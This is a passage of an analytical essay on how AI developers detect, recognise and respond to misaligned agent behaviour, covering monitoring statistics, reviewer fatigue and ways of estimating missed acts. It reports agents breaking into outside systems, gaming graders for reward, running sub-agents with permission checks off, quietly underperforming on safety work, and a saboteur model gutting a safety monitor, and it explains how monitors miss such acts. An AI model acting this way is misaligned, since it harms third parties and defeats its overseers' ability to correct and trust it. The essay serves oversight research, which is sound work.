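The delay is hard to interpret because it combines the time OpenAI took to notice with the time it took to tell the government. If OpenAI knew in June, its monitoring worked and its reporting was slow. If it found out in September, perhaps while searching old records, then for most of the summer neither OpenAI nor the government realised that an agent had broken into a government system. The first case fits the early-exposure argument better, at least regarding what the developer itself knew.

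The access blocks show that the portal's defences were reacting to the agent. However, websites block automated requests all the time, so their owners can't tell from a blocked request that an AI agent will keep trying until it finds a way around.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). (The two cases of agents weakening their own monitoring came out a few days later.)

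The dates suggest that OpenAI found many of the 19 cases by looking back. After the Hugging Face incident, it ran its newest monitoring methods over millions of stored records from training and tests. Such a search would turn up cases from May and June that it had missed at the time. But the total doesn't separate the cases found by the search from those that staff already knew about.

OpenAI's August reports explain more clearly how it found several episodes from those months, whether or not it counts them among the 19.

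| Episode | How OpenAI found it |
|---|---|
| Message board and internet access in May | An internal team saw it |
| Port scanning in June | A security tool raised an alert |
| Takeover of the Artifactory server | The server failed and staff investigated |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Staff found stolen credentials, and Hugging Face recognised them |
| An agent copied the software it was supposed to recreate | The later investigation found it |

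In the last of these, the agent exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface to access the original software, and received a high reward for the copy. Before going ahead, it wondered in its reasoning whether this was a "grading integrity issue". Nothing broke and no outsider was harmed, so without a stored record there would have been little chance of finding the exploit afterwards.

### Damage and slow progress

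An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led that agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and no monitor covered the sub-agents either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out about them because one deleted a large number of jobs.

Visible damage can reveal a misaligned act even where monitoring coverage is zero, but only if the act breaks something that people soon miss. If the sub-agent had copied a sensitive file instead, the original would still have been there, and Anthropic might not have learned that agents were running on the cluster without permission checks. The most dangerous acts on Anthropic's list, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or planting a hidden flaw in code, would leave everything appearing to work.

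The agents that stopped looking for new techniques said so only in their shared notebook. This came to light because their progress was slow, though it took three days for anyone to become curious about it.

Anthropic finds such partial refusals of safety work troubling. Mowshowitz agrees that quietly doing less than the task requires could become dangerous, but he sees the case mainly as a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust. He thinks a model that objects should be free to refuse and to say so. Open refusals would also be easier to notice, because a person would receive the objection directly instead of having to open a notebook. If the agents had kept up the appearance of progress, there would not have been even the clue that led someone to open it.

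### How well the argument did

Mythos Preview's reward-gaming is the closest match to what the early-exposure argument predicts. In February, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats to its answers. The behaviour was odd but harmless, and staff caught it early enough to discard three days of training and resume from a point before the model had learned it. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to exploit flaws in scoring until late in training.

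The break-ins fit less well. There were repeated attempts, as Anthropic's version of the argument expects. With the January case, Claude models attacked real systems in seven runs. But all seven took place in tests built by the same partner, and third-party tests were the largest gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Four attacks on the same company gave no more warning than one. (Anthropic makes the claim only for internal use, and it is debatable whether a partner's tests belong there.)

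Outsiders did not reliably notice misaligned acts. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, and in the UK test of Mythos 5, a user of the targeted site publicly identified the malicious code. But the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. A developer that relies on victims to report misaligned acts will hear mainly from those with good security.

Whether the delays mattered depends on the harm. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials nine days later, or even after three months, though a longer wait would have meant more risk. But if the agents had used their internet access to copy a model's weights to a computer that OpenAI didn't control, learning about it on 20 July might have been too late to recover the weights.

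### Searching the records again

Once a developer knows of one case, it can search for similar ones if it has kept the records. Anthropic's three break-ins and the software copying at OpenAI came to light this way. A known case gives staff a description of what to look for, which they lacked when the act occurred.

OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board in July came from those 198. A search for similar behaviour can therefore start with tasks that no model has solved. Searches can also find near misses. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured test environments that models had exploited, though none of these cases had led to a break-in elsewhere.

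In the running example, the staff have about a 65% chance of recognising at least one misaligned act in a year, and on average they recognise only one of the 520. Suppose that a recognised act prompts the developer to search the whole year's records, that it has kept 90% of them, and that the search finds half of the acts it covers. The developer would then learn of

520 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 234 acts.

One lucky reading would have exposed hundreds of acts that the pipeline had missed. This supports the early-exposure argument, because a developer can recover from very poor monitoring if it stores its records and notices one act. But the calculation assumes that the acts are similar enough for one search to find them all. It also leaves a 35% chance that staff recognise nothing all year and never start to search.

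A misaligned act by one company's model can prompt a search at another company. Hugging Face's detection system exposed OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search. Anthropic then found the January incident while preparing the resulting records for METR. It might not have searched if Hugging Face had noticed nothing or OpenAI had not disclosed its findings.

A search can also miss things. Anthropic's wider search reassuringly found all four known break-ins, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The staff also knew about these cases when they designed the search, so finding them was an easier test than finding an unfamiliar kind of act. No search can recover what nobody recorded, as with the deleted jobs.

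### What the table leaves out

The table of incidents contains only acts that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of misaligned acts are noticed. It would look the same whether people had missed one act out of ten or 991 out of a thousand. Acts are more likely to appear in it if they cause visible damage, involve an outside victim or leave a stored record, and if the company involved publishes its failures. An AI developer that stores little and discloses nothing would not appear in it.

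The selection also hides some of monitors' successes, because when a monitor catches an act early, there may be no incident to report. Anthropic's pipeline found several dangerous actions by Mythos Preview inside the company, and these received far less attention than the break-ins. Monitors have therefore probably done better than the right-hand column suggests, though they did not give the first warning of the break-ins.

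Recent acts are missing too, because some take a long time to discover. The January break-in took about seven months, so an equally hard-to-find act from October 2026 would not come to light until about May 2027. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than the true average, because by December people could have discovered an act from the summer only if it took them less than about six months.

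## Whether a noticed act is dismissed

A person can read the record of a misaligned act and still take no warning from it. A reviewer may close a true flag as a false alarm, and then nobody else hears about the act. In the running example, this failure of recognition has a 50% chance. Alternatively, an organisation may accept that the act happened, and perhaps even publish it, but conclude little from it. This second kind of dismissal comes after recognition, and the running example has no figure for it.

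### Why people miss rare things

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how the rarity of a target affects how often people miss it. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom found one gave up sooner.

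*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest ones. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

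Demanding more evidence for a rarer thing can be perfectly rational. Suppose that a reader forms an impression of how suspicious each record is, and that misaligned sessions score higher on average by d standard deviations. The reader calls a session misaligned if its score passes some threshold. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the reader should put the threshold where the likelihood ratio equals

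β = odds against an act × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If the scores are normally distributed, the reader then recognises a share Φ(d/2 − ln β / d) of the acts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The odds against an act are 1,250 to 1 among the flags that the invented developer's staff pick at random to read. The table assumes d = 3, which describes a good reader.

| How bad the reader considers a miss | Acts recognised | Harmless records wrongly reported, at 50 readings a week |
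|---|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm | 19% | One every seven years |
| 100 times as bad | 74% | One every two weeks |
| 1,250 times as bad | 93% | Three a week |

A good reader who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore dismiss four out of five true flags. A developer looking for a warning should prefer the bottom row, and three needless reports a week are a small burden unless each one requires months of replays. Managers who complain about every needless report will push their staff towards the top row.

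True flags make up about 0.08% of all flags in the running example, so they are also rarer than the targets in most of the experiments. Few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets that appeared less than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied targets that rare by using data from a game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

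The result depended on how often each particular item appeared, even though the players were finding other illegal items all the time. This matters for AI records because ordinary task-chasing is common. A reader who finds an agent overselling its work every day could still miss a kind of act that appears once a year.

A test in a working hospital is more convincing than a game, because players of a game have little at stake. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

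### Alarm fatigue

When targets are rare, people doubt that one is there. Frequent false alarms can also make them less willing to look, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues filmed 38 nurses on a children's ward for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review reports that 11,745 alarms went off in 551 hours of video, and only 50, or one in 235, required any action. The nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond.

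A slow response isn't a dismissal, and some nurses may have known that the child was fine. But *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a research review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That figure doesn't measure how many real emergencies are affected.

Analysts in a security operations centre judge whether alerts on a company's network are real attacks, which is similar to reading AI records. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, asked these analysts about their alarms. Many of the false positives were correct detections of activity with a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual program. Analysts get used to supplying such explanations, and there are plenty of similar explanations for what an AI agent does.

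In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could hardly ever give a correct reason. The sample is very small, and because the 83% covers both true and false alarms, it isn't the chance of recognising a true one. The missing reasons still make dismissals hard to check later, because if the reader of an AI record writes only "looks fine", a second reader has to start again from the beginning.

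### How far this carries over to AI records

The effect is probably smaller for people who read AI records than in the laboratory experiments. Some of the misses in the experiments are slips, in which people press the "nothing there" key out of habit, and a reader who spends 15 minutes on a record has time to correct a slip. The shift is also larger when the experimenter tells people after each picture whether they were right, and someone who closes a true flag on an AI's work usually never finds out that it was true.

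Without such feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. As one category became rarer, people who got no feedback began to count borderline items as part of it that they had previously left out. A reader who sees no serious misaligned acts for months might likewise start to report trivial ones. That would waste time but make the reader less likely to dismiss a serious act.

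On the other hand, searchers in these experiments know what a tool or a tumour looks like, whereas a new kind of misaligned act may not resemble anything the reviewer has seen. The hospital result also held for experts doing their real job. It seems safest to expect that rarity will lead reviewers to miss some acts they would otherwise catch, without using the luggage or mammogram results to estimate how many.

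A developer could measure the loss, and might also reduce it, by adding invented misaligned acts to the records that staff read. In several experiments, a short burst of pictures with many targets, along with feedback, made people readier to report targets during the long stretch with few targets that followed. The invented acts would have to vary, or staff would learn to recognise only those.

### Flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed

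The most direct evidence from an AI company concerns training environments rather than acts by an AI. Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, but the company did not say how many in its statement of 31 August 2026.

Flawed environments were common, so rarity can't explain these dismissals. Pressure is a more likely cause. The company was already behind with repairs, and every flag that a reviewer upheld meant more repairs and one fewer environment to train on, so it was convenient to conclude that a flag was a false alarm.

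These dismissals may have done damage, since Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the summer's break-ins. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants to work more closely with the environments' owners to make flags more precise. More precise flags would be less tempting to dismiss, so the two measures should work better together than either would alone.

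### The audit of three saboteurs

People can also recover evidence that an automated system has lost. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An AI auditor then tested the three saboteurs and two harmless models on simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, had two hours to work out which models were which.

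He judged all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. The AI auditor's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, the model that researchers had trained on the most blatant sabotage.

The auditor had almost always scored the individual transcripts correctly. But all five models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, and this noise hid the sabotage by two of them in the average scores. The auditor's overall summary also left out the examples of sabotage. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

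In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of deceptive and self-preserving phrases that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector". A person who read only that report would probably have dismissed the incident, although the edits leave little doubt that the model sabotaged the monitor.

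The audit is good evidence that a person who reads the right transcripts can recognise open sabotage, but much weaker evidence about weekly reviews. Three of the five models were saboteurs, so Bowman's task resembled the laboratory condition where half of the pictures contain a tool. He was judging whole models and needed only a few clear examples from each, whereas a weekly reader may see one odd session and never get another. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that models trained to be subtle, or to notice tests, would be harder to catch.

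The AI auditor would have found all three saboteurs unaided if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude models that Anthropic had released, so the result doesn't show that automated auditors are generally unreliable. When a company tolerates a lot of minor misbehaviour from its models, both people and AI auditors can dismiss serious misbehaviour more easily.

### Fifty per cent in the running example

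If the invented developer's staff recognise 50% of the acts they read, they have about a 0.2% chance of recognising one particular act and a 65% chance of recognising at least one in a year. The yearly chance would fall to 43% if they recognised only 27% of the acts they read, the players' rate for the rarest items, and rise to 85% if they recognised 92%.

Having two people read each record would not help here. If they judged independently, together they would recognise 75% of the acts in the records they read, but the staff would get through only 25 records a week instead of 50, and the chance of recognising an act within the year would drop to 54%. Second readings make more sense for a developer whose staff already read nearly all the flags.

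The 65% figure depends on each reading being an independent chance to recognise an act. Suppose instead that staff always recognise half of all kinds of act and never recognise the other half, and that the model commits only one kind. The chance that they recognise an act is then 44%, half of the 88% chance that they read one. More sessions could raise this to at most 50%.

### Why an organisation might carry on

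Recognising an act may not change what a company does. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued this in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He imagines a company whose AI already does most of its research. The AI makes a serious attempt to take control of its data centre, and an alarm exposes the attempt just in time. The company's engineers have no doubt about what the AI was trying to do. Shlegeris thinks the company might keep using the model anyway, for reasons that can be set out as four premises.

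1. The model is doing so much of the company's work that switching it off would be extremely costly.
2. Rivals are close behind, and the company believes that they are more reckless. A pause might then seem to make the world less safe.
3. One attempt won't convince people who weren't already worried. AI systems often do strange things, sceptics can say that this one was imitating stories about AI, and it takes expertise to judge the logs.
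4. A general halt would need the agreement of other companies and of governments, some of which fear losing to China.

The first premise looks stronger than it did in 2024. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to the company's August report, quoted by Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

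The second also fits what companies say. In its August statement, Anthropic distinguished putting safety before speed within one company from slowing the whole field, which it said needs coordination between government and industry. It called for a way to do that as soon as possible. But companies sometimes accept delays despite competition. Axios reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. This is only a partial counterexample, because OpenAI was responding to what the model might be able to do, not to something it had caught the model doing.

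The third premise is the easiest to weaken. If the developer can reproduce an attempt, as the UK AI Security Institute did with the attack by Mythos 5, nobody can dismiss it as a fluke. Sceptics could still argue about the motive.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that carrying on is possible. Redwood Research has also taken a more hopeful view in *Catching AIs red-handed*, which calls it plausible that developers will adopt a policy of no longer using a model once they catch it trying to escape. A company that commits to this before it depends on the model does not have to decide under the pressures Shlegeris describes.

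His argument exposes a gap in the early-exposure argument, because the developer can change its beliefs completely without changing its conduct. Even if engineers are certain that their model tried to escape, the warning prevents nothing if they judge that stopping would be worse.

### Challenger and Pearl Harbor

In Shlegeris's scenario, everyone in the company understands how serious the event is. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can lose that understanding over time. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

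Engineers had first seen damage to an O-ring in 1981, though the design allowed for none. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and accepted the risk. The next damaged seal was then within their experience, and each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they accepted that too. The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

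Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, and had made each decision in a way their colleagues considered sound. More honest or careful staff would therefore not have been enough to prevent it.

Roberta Wohlstetter examined a different sort of failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, the United States was reading Japanese diplomatic messages and had many signs that war was coming. Wohlstetter called the signs that pointed to the attack "signals" and the many irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". Much of the noise pointed to other targets, especially in South-East Asia. The signals are easy to pick out now only because everyone knows what happened.

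Individual people dismissed some of the warnings of the Pearl Harbor attack. That morning, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from roughly the same direction, so he reasonably but wrongly assumed the aircraft were those bombers and told the operators not to worry.

The two cases needed different remedies. Bringing scattered reports together might have helped at Pearl Harbor, but the shuttle engineers had already discussed the O-rings at length. They would have needed a limit that they could not move each time the damage exceeded it. OpenAI's trouble before the Hugging Face break-in was closer to Pearl Harbor, since one team saw the agents' message board in May and the people handling incidents in July didn't understand what it meant.

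Anthropic's record more closely resembles the shuttle case. In August, the company attributed the summer's break-ins to two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had already described both in documents about earlier models. In April, it had written that it had seen misaligned actions in service of difficult tasks, and active obfuscation in rare cases, but did not believe that this implied a significantly higher risk of significant harm.

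Such comparisons are easy to push too far, because both books start from a disaster and work backwards. Organisations often accept small deviations, usually without any disaster, and people rarely write histories of those decisions. Nor is every calm assessment normalisation, since some deviations really are minor.

### What moved Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment rose between February and August, which suggests that the company had not simply grown used to misbehaviour. In February, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed that assessment and agreed, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. In April, Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the rating to "low".

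The August change is odd because Anthropic's argument stayed nearly the same. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledged that its reasoning probably still supported "very low". Before reviewing the transcripts of the UK test, it chose "low" because it had become less sure of that reasoning.

That response is sensible. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. If the chance that the argument is unsound rises from 1% to 10%, the total risk rises from about 0.02% to 0.11%, even though no step of the argument has changed. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the steps, agrees that uncertainty about the whole model would justify "low" even for someone who accepted every step.

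Accumulated evidence and individual incidents both seem to have contributed to the change in rating. By April, Anthropic had seen enough internally to change the wording around "very low", but not the rating itself. The rating changed only after several incidents, most of them involving real victims, had become public within about two weeks. These incidents came to light after the August report's cut-off date. The internal evidence may have brought Anthropic close to changing the rating, and the public incidents may then have led it to do so. Without outside victims, the rating might have stayed at "very low" for another six months.

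Anthropic also changed its practices. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. It built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest tests into stronger isolation and extended its offline monitoring.

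Anthropic kept its models in use and, Axios reports, did not slow development broadly. It had no plans to release Model 2, but it described this as normal for an experimental model, so the lack of a release shouldn't count as a response to the incidents.

### Was the response proportionate?

There is a good case for responding to the break-ins by pausing the hacking tests, repairing them and looking for the cause in training, rather than withdrawing every Claude model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report rates the risk of catastrophe, and the break-ins were nowhere near one. They happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, and a model that attacks the wrong company during an exercise isn't necessarily dangerous when it writes ordinary software. Withdrawing every Claude model would have harmed customers and researchers a great deal, while other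 companies' models with similar faults stayed in use.

This case relies on Anthropic's own judgement of what the acts meant, which is a weakness because the company had an interest in the milder reading. The motivated reasoning and recklessness behind the attacks also came from the models, not the test set-up, so better isolation would not remove them. Anthropic also worked on these faults, but it kept using the models heavily in the meantime.

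On balance, the response looks proportionate to what Anthropic had found and is hard to call a dismissal. But it is a poor test of Shlegeris's argument, because pausing some tests and environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the company's best model, and nobody had caught that model trying to escape.

Mowshowitz expects companies to use their judgement when the stakes are high. If a model crossed a safety threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he thinks the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing a threshold. He would still prefer them to keep to their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss it.

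Shlegeris proposes a minimum rule of this kind in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. A company that finds one of its models scheming should say so publicly and stop almost all use of that model and any other at least as capable. It should resume only if independent experts judge that using the model is the best way to reduce risk. The rule applies to acts as serious as trying to escape or sabotaging research during normal use, so the summer's break-ins would probably not have triggered it. The independent experts would also have no say until someone at the company decided that an act was scheming, and that person could still dismiss it as an agent trying too hard to finish its task.

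## What a record without alarms shows

Suppose a year passes and nobody at the hypothetical developer recognises a serious misaligned act. Whether the developer can conclude that its model hardly ever commits one depends on how many sessions the model handled and how likely staff were to recognise such an act if it occurred.

### The rule of three

In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained what doctors can conclude from a trial without any bad outcomes. If each of n patients has a chance p of a severe reaction, the chance that nobody has one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when

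p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 patients take a new drug and none of them reacts badly, the doctors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At any higher rate, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no reactions.

For the 520 million sessions in the running example's year, this "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 6 acts per billion sessions, or three acts in the year. But the rule assumes that someone would have noticed every act, and the developer's staff have only about a 0.2% chance of recognising any given act. If q is that chance, the n sessions provide only as much evidence as n × q fully observed sessions, and the limit becomes 3/(nq).

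| Chance of recognising a given act | Upper limit on the rate | Acts compatible with a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 per billion | 3 |
| 10% | 58 per billion | 30 |
| 0.2% (running example) | 2.9 per million | 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 29 per million | 15,000 |

A year without alarms is therefore compatible with about 1,500 unrecognised acts. The hypothetical model actually commits 520 a year, so about one year in three would pass without an alarm.

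The last column is 3/q, so it doesn't depend on the number of sessions. This is the relevant column for a developer that fears a single irreversible act, because a very low rate per session can still mean many acts.

More use of the model doesn't tighten the limit if the amount of reading stays the same. Each flag that the staff read is about 800 times as likely as an average session to contain an act, and they recognise half of the acts they read, so one reading gives as much evidence as 400 fully observed sessions. The year's 2,600 readings are equivalent to 1.04 million such sessions. That total wouldn't change if the number of sessions doubled or coverage rose from 25% to 100%, because the staff would still read only 50 flags a week. Wider coverage would still help guard against missing acts that cluster in sessions the monitor didn't cover. Without the monitor, 2,600 readings of random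 sessions would be equivalent to only 1,300 fully observed sessions, and the staff could rule out only rates above about one in 430.

All of this treats q as known. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the model's misaligned acts are of a kind the staff never recognise. There would then be at least a 10% chance of a year without alarms, however often the model committed such acts, so the developer could not use such a year to establish any upper limit on their frequency with 95% confidence.

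### How much silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of belief. The odds that the model has a misaligned tendency change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(silence | tendency) / P(silence | no tendency).

If the model has no such tendency, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. The denominator is then 1, and silence is evidence against the tendency only to the extent that an act would have been reported. The table starts from a 10% probability of each tendency, considered separately, and uses the running example's 0.2% chance of recognition.

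| Suspected tendency | Acts in a year | Chance of a silent year | The 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act per 10,000 sessions | 52,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| One act per million | 520 | 35% | 3.8% |
| One act per 100 million | 5 | 99% | 9.9% |
| No acts until a rare opportunity | 0 so far | 100% | 10% |

A year without alarms is strong evidence against a tendency that produces frequent misaligned acts, even with such poor monitoring. It barely changes the probability of a tendency that produces five acts a year, which would be the one to worry about if one of those five were irreversible.

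An absence of alarms is also no evidence about activity that nobody reviews. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's offline monitoring excludes steps in which the model calls no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. He objects that the model could use those steps to plan or to try to persuade a user, without anyone looking. He would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. This would take little effort. At a rate of 0.02%, the monitor in the running example would read about 2,000 sessions a week from across all the model's work, and every kind of activity would have some chance of review.

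### Planting test cases

A developer can estimate q by planting invented misaligned acts in its records and counting how many a human reader recognises and reports. Planted cases also show whether the alarm is on. A single planted request for help with a biological weapon would have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's contractor filters on the first day.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. GovAI argues that what the two companies publish about these tests, such as Anthropic's first-stage flag rates, is not enough for outsiders to judge the whole system. It wants companies to report the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

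The product of those three figures is almost exactly the q that the rule of three needs. In the running example, the figures are 25%, 1.6% (staff read 2% of the 80% that are flagged) and 50%, and their product is 0.2%. Someone who knew only that the monitor flagged 80% of synthetic attacks, and took that for the chance of recognition, would overestimate q by a factor of 400 and think that a silent year allowed for about four acts, when it allows for 1,500.

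GovAI also asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. If misaligned acts typically take three months to detect, a lack of alarms in the last three months is weak evidence that no such acts occurred in that period.

Anthropic's August report partly meets the request about human review, because it includes results for the second-stage filters. Mowshowitz calls the first stage mostly excellent, but notes that the second loses many true flags, in two cases the majority, while cutting false ones by a factor of about 185. Such a filter can still improve detection. If it kept only 40% of the true flags in the running example, it would leave about 14 false flags a week, so the staff could read everything that remained. The chance of recognising a given act would rise from 0.2% to 4%, and a year in which the staff recognised no acts would be consistent with at most 75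 acts instead of 1,500.

Mowshowitz adds that this works only if the filter loses true flags roughly at random. If it always discards flags for one kind of act, q is zero for that kind, whatever the average. A developer should therefore publish results by kind of act as well as overall.

### Whether the planted cases are realistic

Finally, GovAI recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned AI might make, since the other figures mean little otherwise. Real incidents give some idea of how hard this is. Anthropic ran part of the monitoring system from its August report on the records of three of its break-ins.

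- In the Mythos 5 case, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share rose to about 50%.
- In the Opus 4.7 case, the system flagged about half of the actions during the attack.
- It also flagged the case involving the unreleased research model, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it.

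Someone who writes test cases with a deliberate saboteur in mind could easily leave out a model that convinces itself its target is fake. Test cases in which the model comments on the harm would also overstate the detection rate for models that don't comment on it. Records of known incidents avoid these problems, but there are few of them, and they cover only the kinds of act that somebody has already found.

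Testing the whole process at once would also take many planted acts. In the running example, only one planted act in 500 would be recognised, so the developer would have to plant about 5,000 to see ten recognised. Testing each step separately takes far less work. For instance, the developer could give the monitor 200 invented acts and show 30 to the readers. But readers who keep finding planted acts will expect more, and so may recognise a larger share than they would in an ordinary week. Even if they recognised all 30, their true miss rate could be up to about 10% by the rule of three.

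### Comparing two ways of finding acts

A developer can also estimate how many acts it has missed by comparing the acts found by two different methods. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that a monitor finds 40 misaligned acts, staff separately find 10, and 5 of the acts are on both lists. The monitor found half of the acts that the staff found, so it probably found half of all acts:

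estimated total = (40 × 10) / 5 = 80.

The two lists contain 45 different acts, so about 35 are on neither list. If all 10 acts on the staff's list were also on the monitor's, the estimate would be (40 × 10) / 10 = 40, and the monitor would seem to have missed nothing.

Ten cases are too few to be sure of that. A monitor that catches only 74% of acts would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten, and the total number of acts would then be about 54. More seriously, the method assumes the two searches are independent. Suppose there are 200 acts, 40 obvious and 160 subtle. The monitor finds all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, and the staff happen to find a quarter of the obvious ones. The lists would again contain 40 and 10 acts, with all 10 shared, but 160 acts would be missing from both.

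OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this tells outsiders little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. The result does rule out one serious failure, in which the monitor misses things that employees can plainly see.

The two searches are closer to independent if people read randomly chosen sessions without seeing the monitor's results. This works for common misbehaviour. If about 2% of coding sessions contain severe overselling, as in Zhang's study, a random sample of 500 should contain about ten cases, and the developer can check how many of them its monitor flagged. If an act occurs once in a million sessions, the same sample would almost certainly contain no cases, so the developer would have to assume that its monitor detects rare acts about as well as common ones.

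Outside investigators can search again from a different starting point. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate the break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR may look at transcripts from outside the incident period and interview employees, who may share confidential information. Any new case would suggest that others remain, while finding only the known four would be mildly reassuring.

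### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three ignores near misses. A test in which the model had a 10% chance of misbehaving, and happened not to, counts the same as one in which it had no chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones tend to grow predictably with the number of prompts.

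To make their forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to much smaller shares, such as the top one in 100,000. The relationship is linear if the extreme scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard pattern for the largest values in big samples.

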